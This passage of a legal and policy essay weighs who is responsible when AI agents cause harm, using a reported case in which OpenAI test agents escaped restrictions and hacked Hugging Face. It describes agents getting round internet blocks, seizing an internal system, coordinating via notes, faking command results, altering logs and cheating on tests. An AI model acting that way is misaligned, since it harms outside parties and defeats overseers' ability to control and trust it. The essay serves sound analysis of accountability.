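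OpenAI told its agents to work on the test and stay off the internet. They worked on the test but got around the internet restriction. Ferguson's account is therefore right that OpenAI set the agents' goal, but wrong that it directed the attack.

OpenAI's position is weakest on foresight, because it had two months of warnings. On 8 May, according to its technical report, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet with linked files that it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to get onto the internet to fetch the files. Four days later another agent, which needed a missing protein database, left a note asking other agents for it. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and around that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.

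The spreadsheet and the protein database had nothing to do with hacking, so Ferguson cannot attribute these early attempts to an order to hack. The attempts also weaken the idea that the attack came without warning. OpenAI had evidence that agents with blocked tasks would look for a way out and ask one another for help, though it could not have predicted that they would choose Hugging Face in July. It had also trained the prototype behind most of the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

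For a time, OpenAI could have stopped the agents but chose not to. An alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal system as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed that system, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it, and they took it offline. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet the next day.

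From 8 to 19 July the agents acted against OpenAI's intention without the company noticing, so the researchers who called this a loss of control were right, in the middle sense of the term. But the OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said that the company did not monitor its test system by default, although it carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform. OpenAI had therefore given up part of its control before the agents acted. The loss was also temporary, because staff began ending the runs as soon as they understood the alert of 19 July.

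Reconstructing events went better, though at some cost. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained command results that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes the investigators saw were all easy to spot. Agents also altered some logs, but the investigators did not see them successfully edit the source of the transcripts. The main message board held over 70,000 messages and files from less than a week. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR (2026), and relied on AI models for much of the reading. Commenters on LessWrong who had read the full report valued this processing at about $400,000. They also quoted a passage in which one AI reader did not state explicitly that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive.

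Ferguson's confidence in audit trails looks half justified. The records were good enough to settle the main facts, but they showed that agents had pursued an assigned goal using methods nobody had given them. These findings had been public for a month when he said the trails showed systems doing as they were told.

None of the three answers covers the whole episode. Ferguson's best fits the decisions OpenAI made before the attack. The third comes closest to describing how the attack began, and the second describes the eleven days that followed.

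### Responsibility for the goal, the permissions and the containment

Those decisions matter because someone can be responsible for the conditions that led to an act without having directed it. OpenAI chose the goal and included tasks that may have been impossible, although its experience in May had given it reason to think that impossible tasks were dangerous. It also decided which safeguards to remove, left monitoring off, and restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal system. People made these choices, and a critic can judge them without settling whether the agents were "rogue".

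In the PocketOS case, the answers to the same questions involve several companies. Brinsa points out that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. PocketOS had left a powerful key where the agent could use it, its cloud provider carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and the developer had trained the model that used the key.

Brinsa gives a simpler example, in which a user asks an agent to draft a reply to a customer's complaint. The user's employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the firm that built the application has set the agent to send emails without confirmation. If the agent emails out private information, the user's request explains very little of what went wrong.

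Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, uses promise theory to trace responsibility through such a chain. Promise theory models independent actors, each of which can make commitments only for itself. Whoever receives an offer decides whether to accept it and is responsible for that decision. For instance, when a model proposes a command, the software around the model does not have to run it. Burgess concludes that the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it.

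This works well when the parties have agreed to deal with one another. Hugging Face had made no such agreement, but its servers received the agents' requests and granted some of them, so a strict reading would make Hugging Face responsible for letting the attackers in. Burgess limits this problem by making the agent, and therefore its owner, responsible for cleaning up any mess that involves third parties, an exception he needs whenever the victim is a stranger.

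A developer that must answer for these choices does not always have to pay for the harm. Reed and colleagues note that the law does not hold people absolutely responsible for the failures of their machines or of the people who act for them. Their responsibility depends on which risks they could foresee and what they did about them. On the published facts, OpenAI would find both points uncomfortable to address. A developer that had watched its agent closely and acted on every warning would be in a much stronger position, even if the agent still hurt someone.

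### Whether there is a responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that for some machines there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible. People traditionally blamed a machine's manufacturer or operator because those people could know what it would do and could control it. But a machine that learns from experience changes its own behaviour, so its makers cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do. Holding them responsible would mean blaming them for something they could neither foresee nor control. Matthias thought society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

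Today's agents differ somewhat from his machines, since a model's weights usually stay fixed while customers use it. His argument still applies, because the developer cannot list what the agent will do even though the learning happens earlier, in training.

One reply is that Matthias asks for too precise a prediction. If someone keeps a tiger in a garden and it gets out, people blame the owner, even though the owner couldn't have predicted whom it would bite or when. The example gives good reason to blame a careless owner. It gives a weaker reason to blame one who built a good enclosure and checked it daily, and in that case Matthias may be right that nobody deserves blame.

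Other philosophers accept that possibility but deny that it settles much, because "responsibility" covers several things, and one can be missing while others remain. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish culpability, the duty to account for one's actions to other people, the duty to account for them to the public, and the duty to prevent harm. They trace the gaps to different causes, some of them organisational or legal, so a remedy for one gap may not close another. For an agent's victim, the most useful distinction is between blame, liability and the duty to explain.

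Blame requires a person at fault, and it is the hardest of the three to assign. John Danaher's *Robots, Law, and the Retribution Gap* (2016) argues that people who suffer harm want someone to punish, and that when a robot causes the harm, they will have no suitable target. The danger is that they will blame the wrong person. At OpenAI, the obvious person to blame would be whoever was on call on 27 June, though that person had not designed the test or decided how closely to monitor it.

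The law often makes people bear a loss without blaming them, as when it holds careful employers liable for what their employees do. Matthias's case is least convincing where he extends his gap from moral blame to legal liability, because legislators can make a blameless company pay. Whether they should depends on fairness and incentives, and cannot be settled by showing that the machine was unpredictable.

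Responsibility gaps can also arise for reasons unrelated to learning. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only when the same party has both the knowledge and the ability to control the risk. An agent's supply chain often divides these between companies. Contracts or disclosure rules could narrow such a gap, because it comes from how companies divide their work.

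The duty to explain requires only that someone has the records and can read them, though that may not be enough to explain why a model acted as it did. A company can still say which agents were its own, what it had asked them to do and when it found out what they had done, without first admitting fault or agreeing to pay. The moderator of the German wiki waited about three months for OpenAI to admit even that the agents were its own.

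## The view that existing law already makes companies answer for their agents

The Trump administration believes that courts and existing agencies can hold companies responsible for their agents without new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Zweifel-Keegan reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson would consider new powers only after product liability and consumer protection law had proved insufficient.

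There is a good case for this view. Negligence law is already in force, while a bill introduced today might take years to pass. Negligence law can also cover a new technology without naming it. Judges extended it from carriages to cars by asking what a careful person would have done, and the answer changes as people learn more. Nobody writing a rulebook in 2024 would have thought to cover agents that leave notes for one another, but a court can ask whether a careful company would have stopped a test after finding the notes. Even Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor who wants new legislation, sees strengths in the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes him telling a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that it is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations.

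Ferguson also worries that if Congress does legislate, it could listen only to the companies that already lead the market. Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, is much keener on legislation but shares this worry. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Hawley complained that AI executives call their product out of control, deny responsibility for it and then want to write the regulations.

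Bessent's statement overstates existing law, which does not make creators liable for everything they build. A victim usually has to prove that the company was careless or broke a particular statute, or that its product was defective. The strength of the administration's position therefore depends on how likely victims are to prove one of these.

The White House has also relied on measures other than lawsuits. On 29 September AI executives signed safety commitments there, which President Trump called "morally binding". On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. Stanciuc reports that this instruction came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the false tip to the police during testing.

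### The FTC's powers and its investigation

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires proof that the company meant to do harm, so the law is useful against companies whose agents did something nobody intended.

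In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC use this power against the hotel group Wyndham for weak computer security after hackers stole guests' payment details. The FTC could similarly argue that a company acts unfairly if it runs agents with hacking skills and does too little to contain them.

In such a case over the Hugging Face attack, it would be easy to show that Hugging Face's users could not have avoided the intrusion, since they knew nothing about OpenAI's test. Substantial injury to consumers would be harder to show, because the agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and most of the known harm fell on Hugging Face itself. Ferguson insisted on proof of substantial, unavoidable harm when he dissented in the Rytr case, and the commission cancelled its order against Rytr after he became chairman. OpenAI's lawyers would quote that dissent, but it is compatible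 with a case against OpenAI, because the Rytr case concerned what customers might do with a writing tool, whereas OpenAI was itself running the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

At the end of September, news reports confirmed that the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the investigation covers the companies' safety controls on agents, their handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents acted outside their test environments. METR's inclusion is surprising because it tests models rather than selling them. It is also a nonprofit, which the FTC Act mostly does not cover, so the commission may be more interested in METR's records than in its conduct.

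The investigation may be most valuable for the documents it obtains. The FTC can demand internal records before it files any case, whereas a private plaintiff generally has to sue first. It could obtain OpenAI's unpublished prompt and any messages staff exchanged before they restarted the tests in July. The commission could also treat the White House commitments as promises to the public, and a company that broke them might then be liable for deception. Zweifel-Keegan thinks companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and what limits they enforced.

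The FTC is much less useful for compensating victims. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main means of recovering money for consumers. A typical case ends in an order governing the company's future conduct, with fines if the company disobeys. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover its costs.

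### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law's central provision, which bars such a defendant from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore cannot use that defence in a California court.

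AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a new duty, so the plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. In the bookshop case, the software firm could not blame its agent for deleting the florist's records, but it could blame the bookshop's owner for giving the agent too much access.

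The permitted arguments can come close to the forbidden one, which is blaming the agent. A company that says it could not have foreseen what happened will offer evidence that its agent behaved unpredictably, and a company blaming the agent would say the same thing. Judges will have to separate the two arguments. A sensible rule would allow evidence about what the company knew and did, but exclude any suggestion that the agent's independence itself excuses the company.

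### How Hugging Face could sue for negligence

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, it would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI breached that duty, that the breach caused the intrusion, and that Hugging Face suffered damage of a kind the law compensates.

The duty seems easy to establish at first. California's rule of ordinary care protects strangers too, and courts make exceptions only for policy reasons. A company that tests hacking agents creates an obvious danger for anyone whose computers the agents might reach. Hugging Face could show this with little more than OpenAI's published description of the test.

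An exception to negligence liability could defeat Hugging Face's claim. People generally cannot recover purely financial losses from someone with whom they had no special relationship. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses near a huge gas leak, which had lost income when residents moved away but had suffered no injury or property damage. OpenAI would argue that Hugging Face also lost only money. Hugging Face would reply that the agents damaged its property by tampering with its machines so badly that it had to rebuild them. Courts have not settled whether compromised servers count as damaged property, and a judge could dismiss the case on this point before anyone heard evidence about the message board.

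Breach concerns what a careful company would have done. In a well-known 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose that monitoring a test costs $100,000 and reduces the chance of a $20 million intrusion by two percentage points. The monitoring prevents an expected loss of $400,000, so a company that skips it is careless. Courts rarely have such clear numbers, but they weigh the same factors.

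Hugging Face's best argument under this test is that OpenAI already monitored agents elsewhere and could have monitored these without changing their scores. The decision to remove the filters would be harder to attack, because the evaluation required it. Hugging Face would also want the messages from 27 June, when staff let a run continue after an alert, and records showing who approved the restart on 7 July.

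OpenAI would answer that it responded to the trouble. According to its account, its security team opened a security incident on 5 July, then closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system that the agents had crashed. A jury might consider these precautions reasonable for a team that saw an ordinary security fault. They made that system safer but did not make the agents less inclined to take over systems. OpenAI might also point out that other organisations had tested models with reduced safeguards, but a court can find that a whole industry has been careless.

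Hugging Face could also argue that OpenAI trained its agents carelessly. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. If so, the company had taught its agents some of the conduct it later called unexpected. To prove carelessness, Hugging Face would need training records and expert testimony on what OpenAI should have noticed at the time.

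On causation, Hugging Face must show that the intrusion would not have happened without the careless act. OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach helps Hugging Face, but Hugging Face would also have to show that someone would have acted on the alert. OpenAI could argue, awkwardly, that its staff received an alert in June and let the test continue. The restart is stronger evidence, because agents were on the internet the day after OpenAI resumed its tests, and those agents could not have attacked anyone if the tests had stayed off.

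Courts also consider whether something that came between the careless act and the harm should relieve the defendant of responsibility. A stranger's deliberate crime sometimes does. AB 316 appears to prevent OpenAI from treating its agents as strangers of this kind. OpenAI could still argue that others contributed to the harm, since the agents used login credentials that some of Hugging Face's users had left exposed. Californian courts would then divide the responsibility, which could lower the award without defeating the claim.

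Hugging Face would need bills and records to prove damage. It could claim for outside investigators, new machines and staff time, but not for improvements it would have made anyway. It might add the cost of hunting for an unknown attacker. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI confirmed its role about ten days after the attack. By its own account, OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, so Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI should have known sooner. Even if Hugging Face won completely, the award might be small for a company of OpenAI's size, which weakens Bessent's argument that the fear of lawsuits will keep developers careful.

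### What OpenAI could have foreseen

The negligence case depends largely on foreseeability. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that nobody would have expected, and was severely burned. He won because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them. In deciding whether a defendant owed a duty, the California Supreme Court similarly asks whether the general category of careless conduct is likely enough to cause the kind of harm suffered.

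The two sides would therefore argue about how to describe the harm. OpenAI would prefer a narrow description, in which hundreds of agents organised themselves to break into a particular company to disguise their cheating. Hardly anyone could have predicted that. Hugging Face would say that agents in a hacking test got out and hacked someone. This broader description seems fairer, because the precautions against an escape are the same whoever the victim is. But a description as broad as "an AI does something bad" would make every accident foreseeable, and the requirement would no longer protect anyone.

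People had known for some time that models cheat on difficult tests. In September 2024 OpenAI described a hacking exercise in which its o1 model faced a task that had failed to start properly. The model found a fault in the surrounding test system and used it to get the flag. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks where it could see how the scoring worked, but in below 1% of runs on a larger set of mostly different tasks. These cases show that cheating depends heavily on the task and that a hacking test can provoke it. Neither report showed a model harming anyone outside a test.

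The events of May to July 2026 fill much of that gap. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, conclude that OpenAI missed multiple chances to spot its agents' activity. By the time it restarted the tests, OpenAI had seen an escape to the internet and a takeover of one of its own systems, but no outside victim. It would find it hard to persuade a court that an intrusion into someone else's system was a different kind of harm from the one it had already seen.

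The number of agents makes OpenAI's position worse. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. If each agent independently had only a one in 1,000 chance of starting an attack on an outsider, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. Real agents influence one another, so the calculation is only an illustration. But a company that runs thousands of agents should expect behaviour that would be very unlikely in any one of them, and on this message board one agent's idea could reach hundreds of others.

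OpenAI's best reply is that this evidence looks clearer in hindsight. Different teams saw different signals, and a court must judge the company by what it knew or should have known at the time. That reply is somewhat persuasive for the early signals in May, but much less so for the restart in July. Anyone who ran a similar test after OpenAI's public admission on 21 July could hardly make the same argument. The UK AI Security Institute's agent began deceiving a software project four days after that admission.

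### The missing intent in hacking law

The existing-law view is weakest on criminal liability. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). No published account identifies anyone at OpenAI who knew during the attack that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

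Lawyers who have looked at the problem are mostly doubtful about a prosecution. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the law's current wording. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) considers the same conduct plainly criminal if a human knowingly does it, but finds the question more complex when an agent does.

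At the Senate hearing, Ohm said that if a reader replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the July attack, the result would read like a criminal indictment that contained a confession. The replacement matters legally because courts can attribute an employee's intent to the company the employee was working for. With an agent, there is no intent to attribute, so prosecutors would have to find intent in a person.

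Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks repeated incidents could solve this problem. He told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents could do. After several incidents, he argued, another one would be "at a minimum knowing". This is a good argument about negligence, but it stretches the criminal law, because knowing that an agent might break into a system is not the same as intending it to. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the defendant believed that a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The published record shows that OpenAI missed and misjudged signals, which is different from deliberate ignorance. The CFAA punishes some reckless damage, but only when the access that led to it was intentional.

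Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in remarks that Stanciuc quotes that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody might be liable under current law. He is right about crime but too pessimistic about a case like Hugging Face's, where a victim has a plausible negligence claim. His concern applies best to a company that watched its agents closely and had no useful warning before they hurt someone. Nobody would have intended the harm or been careless, so the victim would probably have to bear the loss.

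Ohm's position falls between Weil's and the administration's. He told the subcommittee that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law offered some ways to hold companies accountable, but he expected "a lot of confusing case law" if Congress did nothing more. He suggested letting victims of an agent's attack sue the developer or deployer under the CFAA. The Act already allows some civil suits, but only over conduct that violates it, so a victim today faces the same problem of intent as a prosecutor. He also recommended strict liability for the gravest harms, such as death or damage to critical infrastructure.

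### The first lawsuit over the attack

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. The case will test how far these older laws extend. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC described it as apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. OpenAI called the attack a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

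Hugging Face is not a party. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, called it the obvious potential plaintiff and attributed its inaction to unspecified "structural reasons". One possible reason is that OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer at the time of the attack. Hugging Face's inaction is a problem for anyone who relies on lawsuits, because courts can make companies careful only if someone sues, and victims may prefer to keep a large customer or settle quietly.

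LASST therefore needed its own grounds to sue. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a plaintiff to show that it was injured itself. In its complaint, LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer under the same law because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy.

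The underlying accusation is that OpenAI broke the state's hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. The part about causing access fits a company that acts through software, and AB 316 should stop OpenAI from saying that the agents acted on their own. But the law still requires knowledge, so OpenAI can say that it did not know what was happening, which denies part of the claim and does not blame the AI. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's reply that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. The published evidence shows that OpenAI knew of earlier escapes, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among its main findings that the company was unaware of the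 attack on Hugging Face.

LASST wants an order against future hacking and does not seek damages. Bot Mutiny quotes the proposed wording, which would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's systems without authorisation, whether directly or through agents. Read strictly, this would ban only conduct that OpenAI denies. An order to monitor every hacking test, or to stop a test after an unexplained escape, would do more to prevent another incident like the one in July. The complaint also asks for any other relief the court considers proper, so a judge could go further.

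Other suits against OpenAI use broader legal theories but began with complaints about its chatbot. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the suit Florida filed in June against the company and Altman, its chief executive, for marketing ChatGPT as safe. On 28 September the state's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction in that case to block the development of models without independent oversight. Another complaint filed in San Francisco, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), combines negligence with strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn. Someone harmed by an agent could make the same claims, though product liability fits a case where an agent deletes a customer's database better than one where an internal prototype that OpenAI never sold carries out an attack.

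### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, want to close the gap in hacking law. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA so that operators and developers of agents could face criminal and civil liability. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises the bill's main provisions.

An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers who committed, attempted or conspired to commit hacking offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

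The provision on developers would make the larger change. Leading developers measure their models' hacking skills before release, so they could rarely deny knowing about them. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is close to the question in a negligence claim. Under Hawley's description of the bill, prosecutors would seem to have more to prove. Roll Call reports that he presented it as making companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness normally means ignoring a serious risk one knows about, whereas a company that "should have known" about a risk may never have thought about it.

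The difference matters because executives whose products cause damage might go to jail, as Murphy has said. American law does sometimes punish carelessness as a crime, for example when a company negligently pollutes a river. But companies that handle industrial waste have established standards to follow, and developers have not agreed on comparable standards for safe hacking tests. Without them, a jury would decide after the event whether a company's safeguards had been reasonable enough to keep its executives out of prison.

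Under the bill, OpenAI would have been both operator and developer in the Hugging Face case. Prosecutors would have a fairly strong argument under the developer's provision, because OpenAI knew its models could hack, had removed their filters and had not monitored the test by default. The operator's provision would be harder to use if it requires the operator to know that damage will follow. A critic would call the restart on 7 July reckless, but OpenAI's staff may have believed they had fixed the problem.

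The bill would do little for people whom agents harm in other ways. The bookshop's agent had permission to use the server where it deleted the florist's records. The German wiki let anyone edit its pages, and a false tip to the police does not require breaking into a computer. These victims would still need to rely on negligence or consumer protection law.

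## The view that developers should pay even when they took reasonable care

When a careful developer's AI agent harms a stranger, negligence law leaves the loss with the stranger. Supporters of strict liability think this is wrong because the developer chose to take the risk and hoped to profit from it, while the stranger did neither. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) describes strict liability as a way to shift risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue.

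Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor, has made the fullest case for this view. He argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main means of governing advanced AI, with regulation filling the gaps. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, has drafted a federal bill along similar lines. Weil's or Trahan's proposal might have helped Hugging Face, but Paul Ohm's, which covers only the gravest harms, would not have.

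### A developer that takes every worthwhile precaution

Some harm will remain even if a company takes every precaution that Learned Hand's test (B < P × L) requires, because some precautions cost more than the harm they would prevent.

Suppose a developer sells an agent that repairs databases. The agent makes a million repairs a year, and without precautions 100 of them would destroy a stranger's data, at an average loss of $50,000 each. The expected harm is $5 million a year. The developer considers three precautions.

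| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly harm it would prevent | Does B < P × L require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up data before every deletion | $1 million | $3 million (60 incidents) | Yes |
| Have a second model check risky commands | $0.8 million | $1 million (20 incidents) | Yes |
| Have a person approve every deletion | $6 million | $1 million (the last 20 incidents) | No |

A careful developer buys the backups and the second model. The 20 incidents that remain each year cost $1 million in total, or $1 for each repair. Under negligence, the 20 strangers bear that loss. Strict liability makes the developer pay it but leads to the same precautions, because $1 million in damages is less than the $6 million in wages it would cost to have people approve deletions.

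Negligence and strict liability differ in how much people use the agent. Say each repair costs the developer $4, precautions included, and competition keeps the price near cost. Under negligence customers pay $4. Under strict liability they pay $5, since the developer must also cover the damages. If 100,000 of the repairs are worth only about $4.50 each to the customer, those customers will stop buying and incidents will fall from 20 to 18. Society is $50,000 better off without those repairs, because they were worth $450,000 to customers but cost $400,000 to carry out and did $100,000 of harm to strangers.

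The economist Steven Shavell made the general argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that courts in negligence cases consider how carefully someone did an activity, but rarely how often they did it. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been adequate. He expects courts to ask similarly whether AI companies followed established safety practices, but not whether they should have built such a system at all.

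Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for better precautions. In the example, a cheap substitute for human approval could save the developer up to $900,000 a year in damages. Under negligence, the substitute would save it nothing, because a court would not expect the developer to use a method that nobody had invented. This matters more for AI than for databases in general because, as Weil points out, nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues more broadly that liability encourages companies to look for risks before release.

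One drawback is that victims may become careless. A florist who is sure of compensation has less reason to keep a backup. Courts can reduce the award when the victim was at fault, but they would then have to decide how much care a florist should take against an agent she has never heard of.

The case is also weaker for customers than for strangers. A customer who loses files can switch to another developer, and fear of losing customers gives developers some reason to be careful. Strangers have no such influence, and they are less able than the developer to absorb a loss. The developer can spread $1 million over a million repairs, but a single $50,000 loss might close the florist's shop.

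### What the injured person cannot prove

The example assumes that a court can tell which precautions were worthwhile, but an agent's victim may not know what precautions the developer took. Weil imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. The user was not careless. To win against the developer, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that it should have taken and that would have prevented the theft. There may be no such precaution, or the evidence may be in training records the victims have never seen.

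Unpredictability is therefore a reason for strict liability, although it tends to help the defendant under negligence. If the developer cannot explain why its agent turned to phishing, an injured stranger can hardly show which change in training would have stopped it. Lawyers who defend companies see the same difficulty. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

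Anyone suing over the Hugging Face attack would have more evidence than most victims, because OpenAI published a long technical report. They could point to the alert of 27 June and the restart on 7 July. Under negligence, each admission in such a report makes the company more likely to lose in court, which gives it a reason to publish less. Strict liability would weaken that reason, because a developer that had to pay anyway would lose less by admitting that it had missed a warning.

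A developer that had to pay even when it took reasonable care would still have a motive to hide that the agent was its own. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove who caused the harm. The moderator of the German wiki could not have sued anyone under strict liability or a negligence rule during the months when he did not know whose agents were filling his site.

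### Whether running an agent is abnormally dangerous

American courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, should be treated the same way. If judges agreed, victims would not have to wait for Congress to pass a law. Porcaro made a similar argument in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), eight days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. He considered the known loss of data fairly benign but thought it easy to imagine agents reaching more sensitive targets.

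Judges often follow the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute. Its current version has two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. An older version, which California courts have used, lists six factors to weigh:

- how likely harm is
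- how serious it would be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether the place is suitable
- whether the activity's value to the community outweighs its dangers

Whether care can remove the risk is a hard question for agents. In a 1990 federal appeals case, Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to a toxic chemical leak from a railway tank car near Chicago, because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak and negligence law was therefore enough. OpenAI could use the same reasoning, since its own estimate of what better monitoring would have caught suggests that ordinary care might have prevented the breach. Stronger evidence that OpenAI was careless would therefore weaken a plaintiff's argument that care could not have helped.

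The plaintiff could answer that the danger of the activity matters more than the cause of the particular accident. Blasting, for example, is abnormally dangerous even if the blaster was drunk when an accident happened. The plaintiff could support this argument by calling the unnamed OpenAI employee who said it was impossible to patch every opening a creative AI could find. But a court would want to know how much risk remains in a well-run test, and nobody has measured that.

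Common usage is a problem for claims about agents in ordinary service. Courts do not treat driving as abnormally dangerous, although it kills many people, because nearly everyone does it. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines already deploy AI agents. "Running an AI agent" is therefore too broad a description of the dangerous activity. "Running thousands of agents with hacking skills and no filters" fits the doctrine much better, because only a handful of organisations do it.

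Even then, Hugging Face would have trouble showing "physical harm", because of the same dispute about damaged servers that could defeat its negligence claim. The doctrine would suit a case in which an agent injured patients by shutting down a hospital's equipment.

A legislature can avoid these difficulties by declaring an activity dangerous by statute. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, offers state legislatures a model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A victim would not have to prove a defect, and the developer could not argue in its defense that its model had acted on its own. The bill would leave smaller losses, including Hugging Face's, to existing law.

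### Trahan's draft bill and the Rhode Island model

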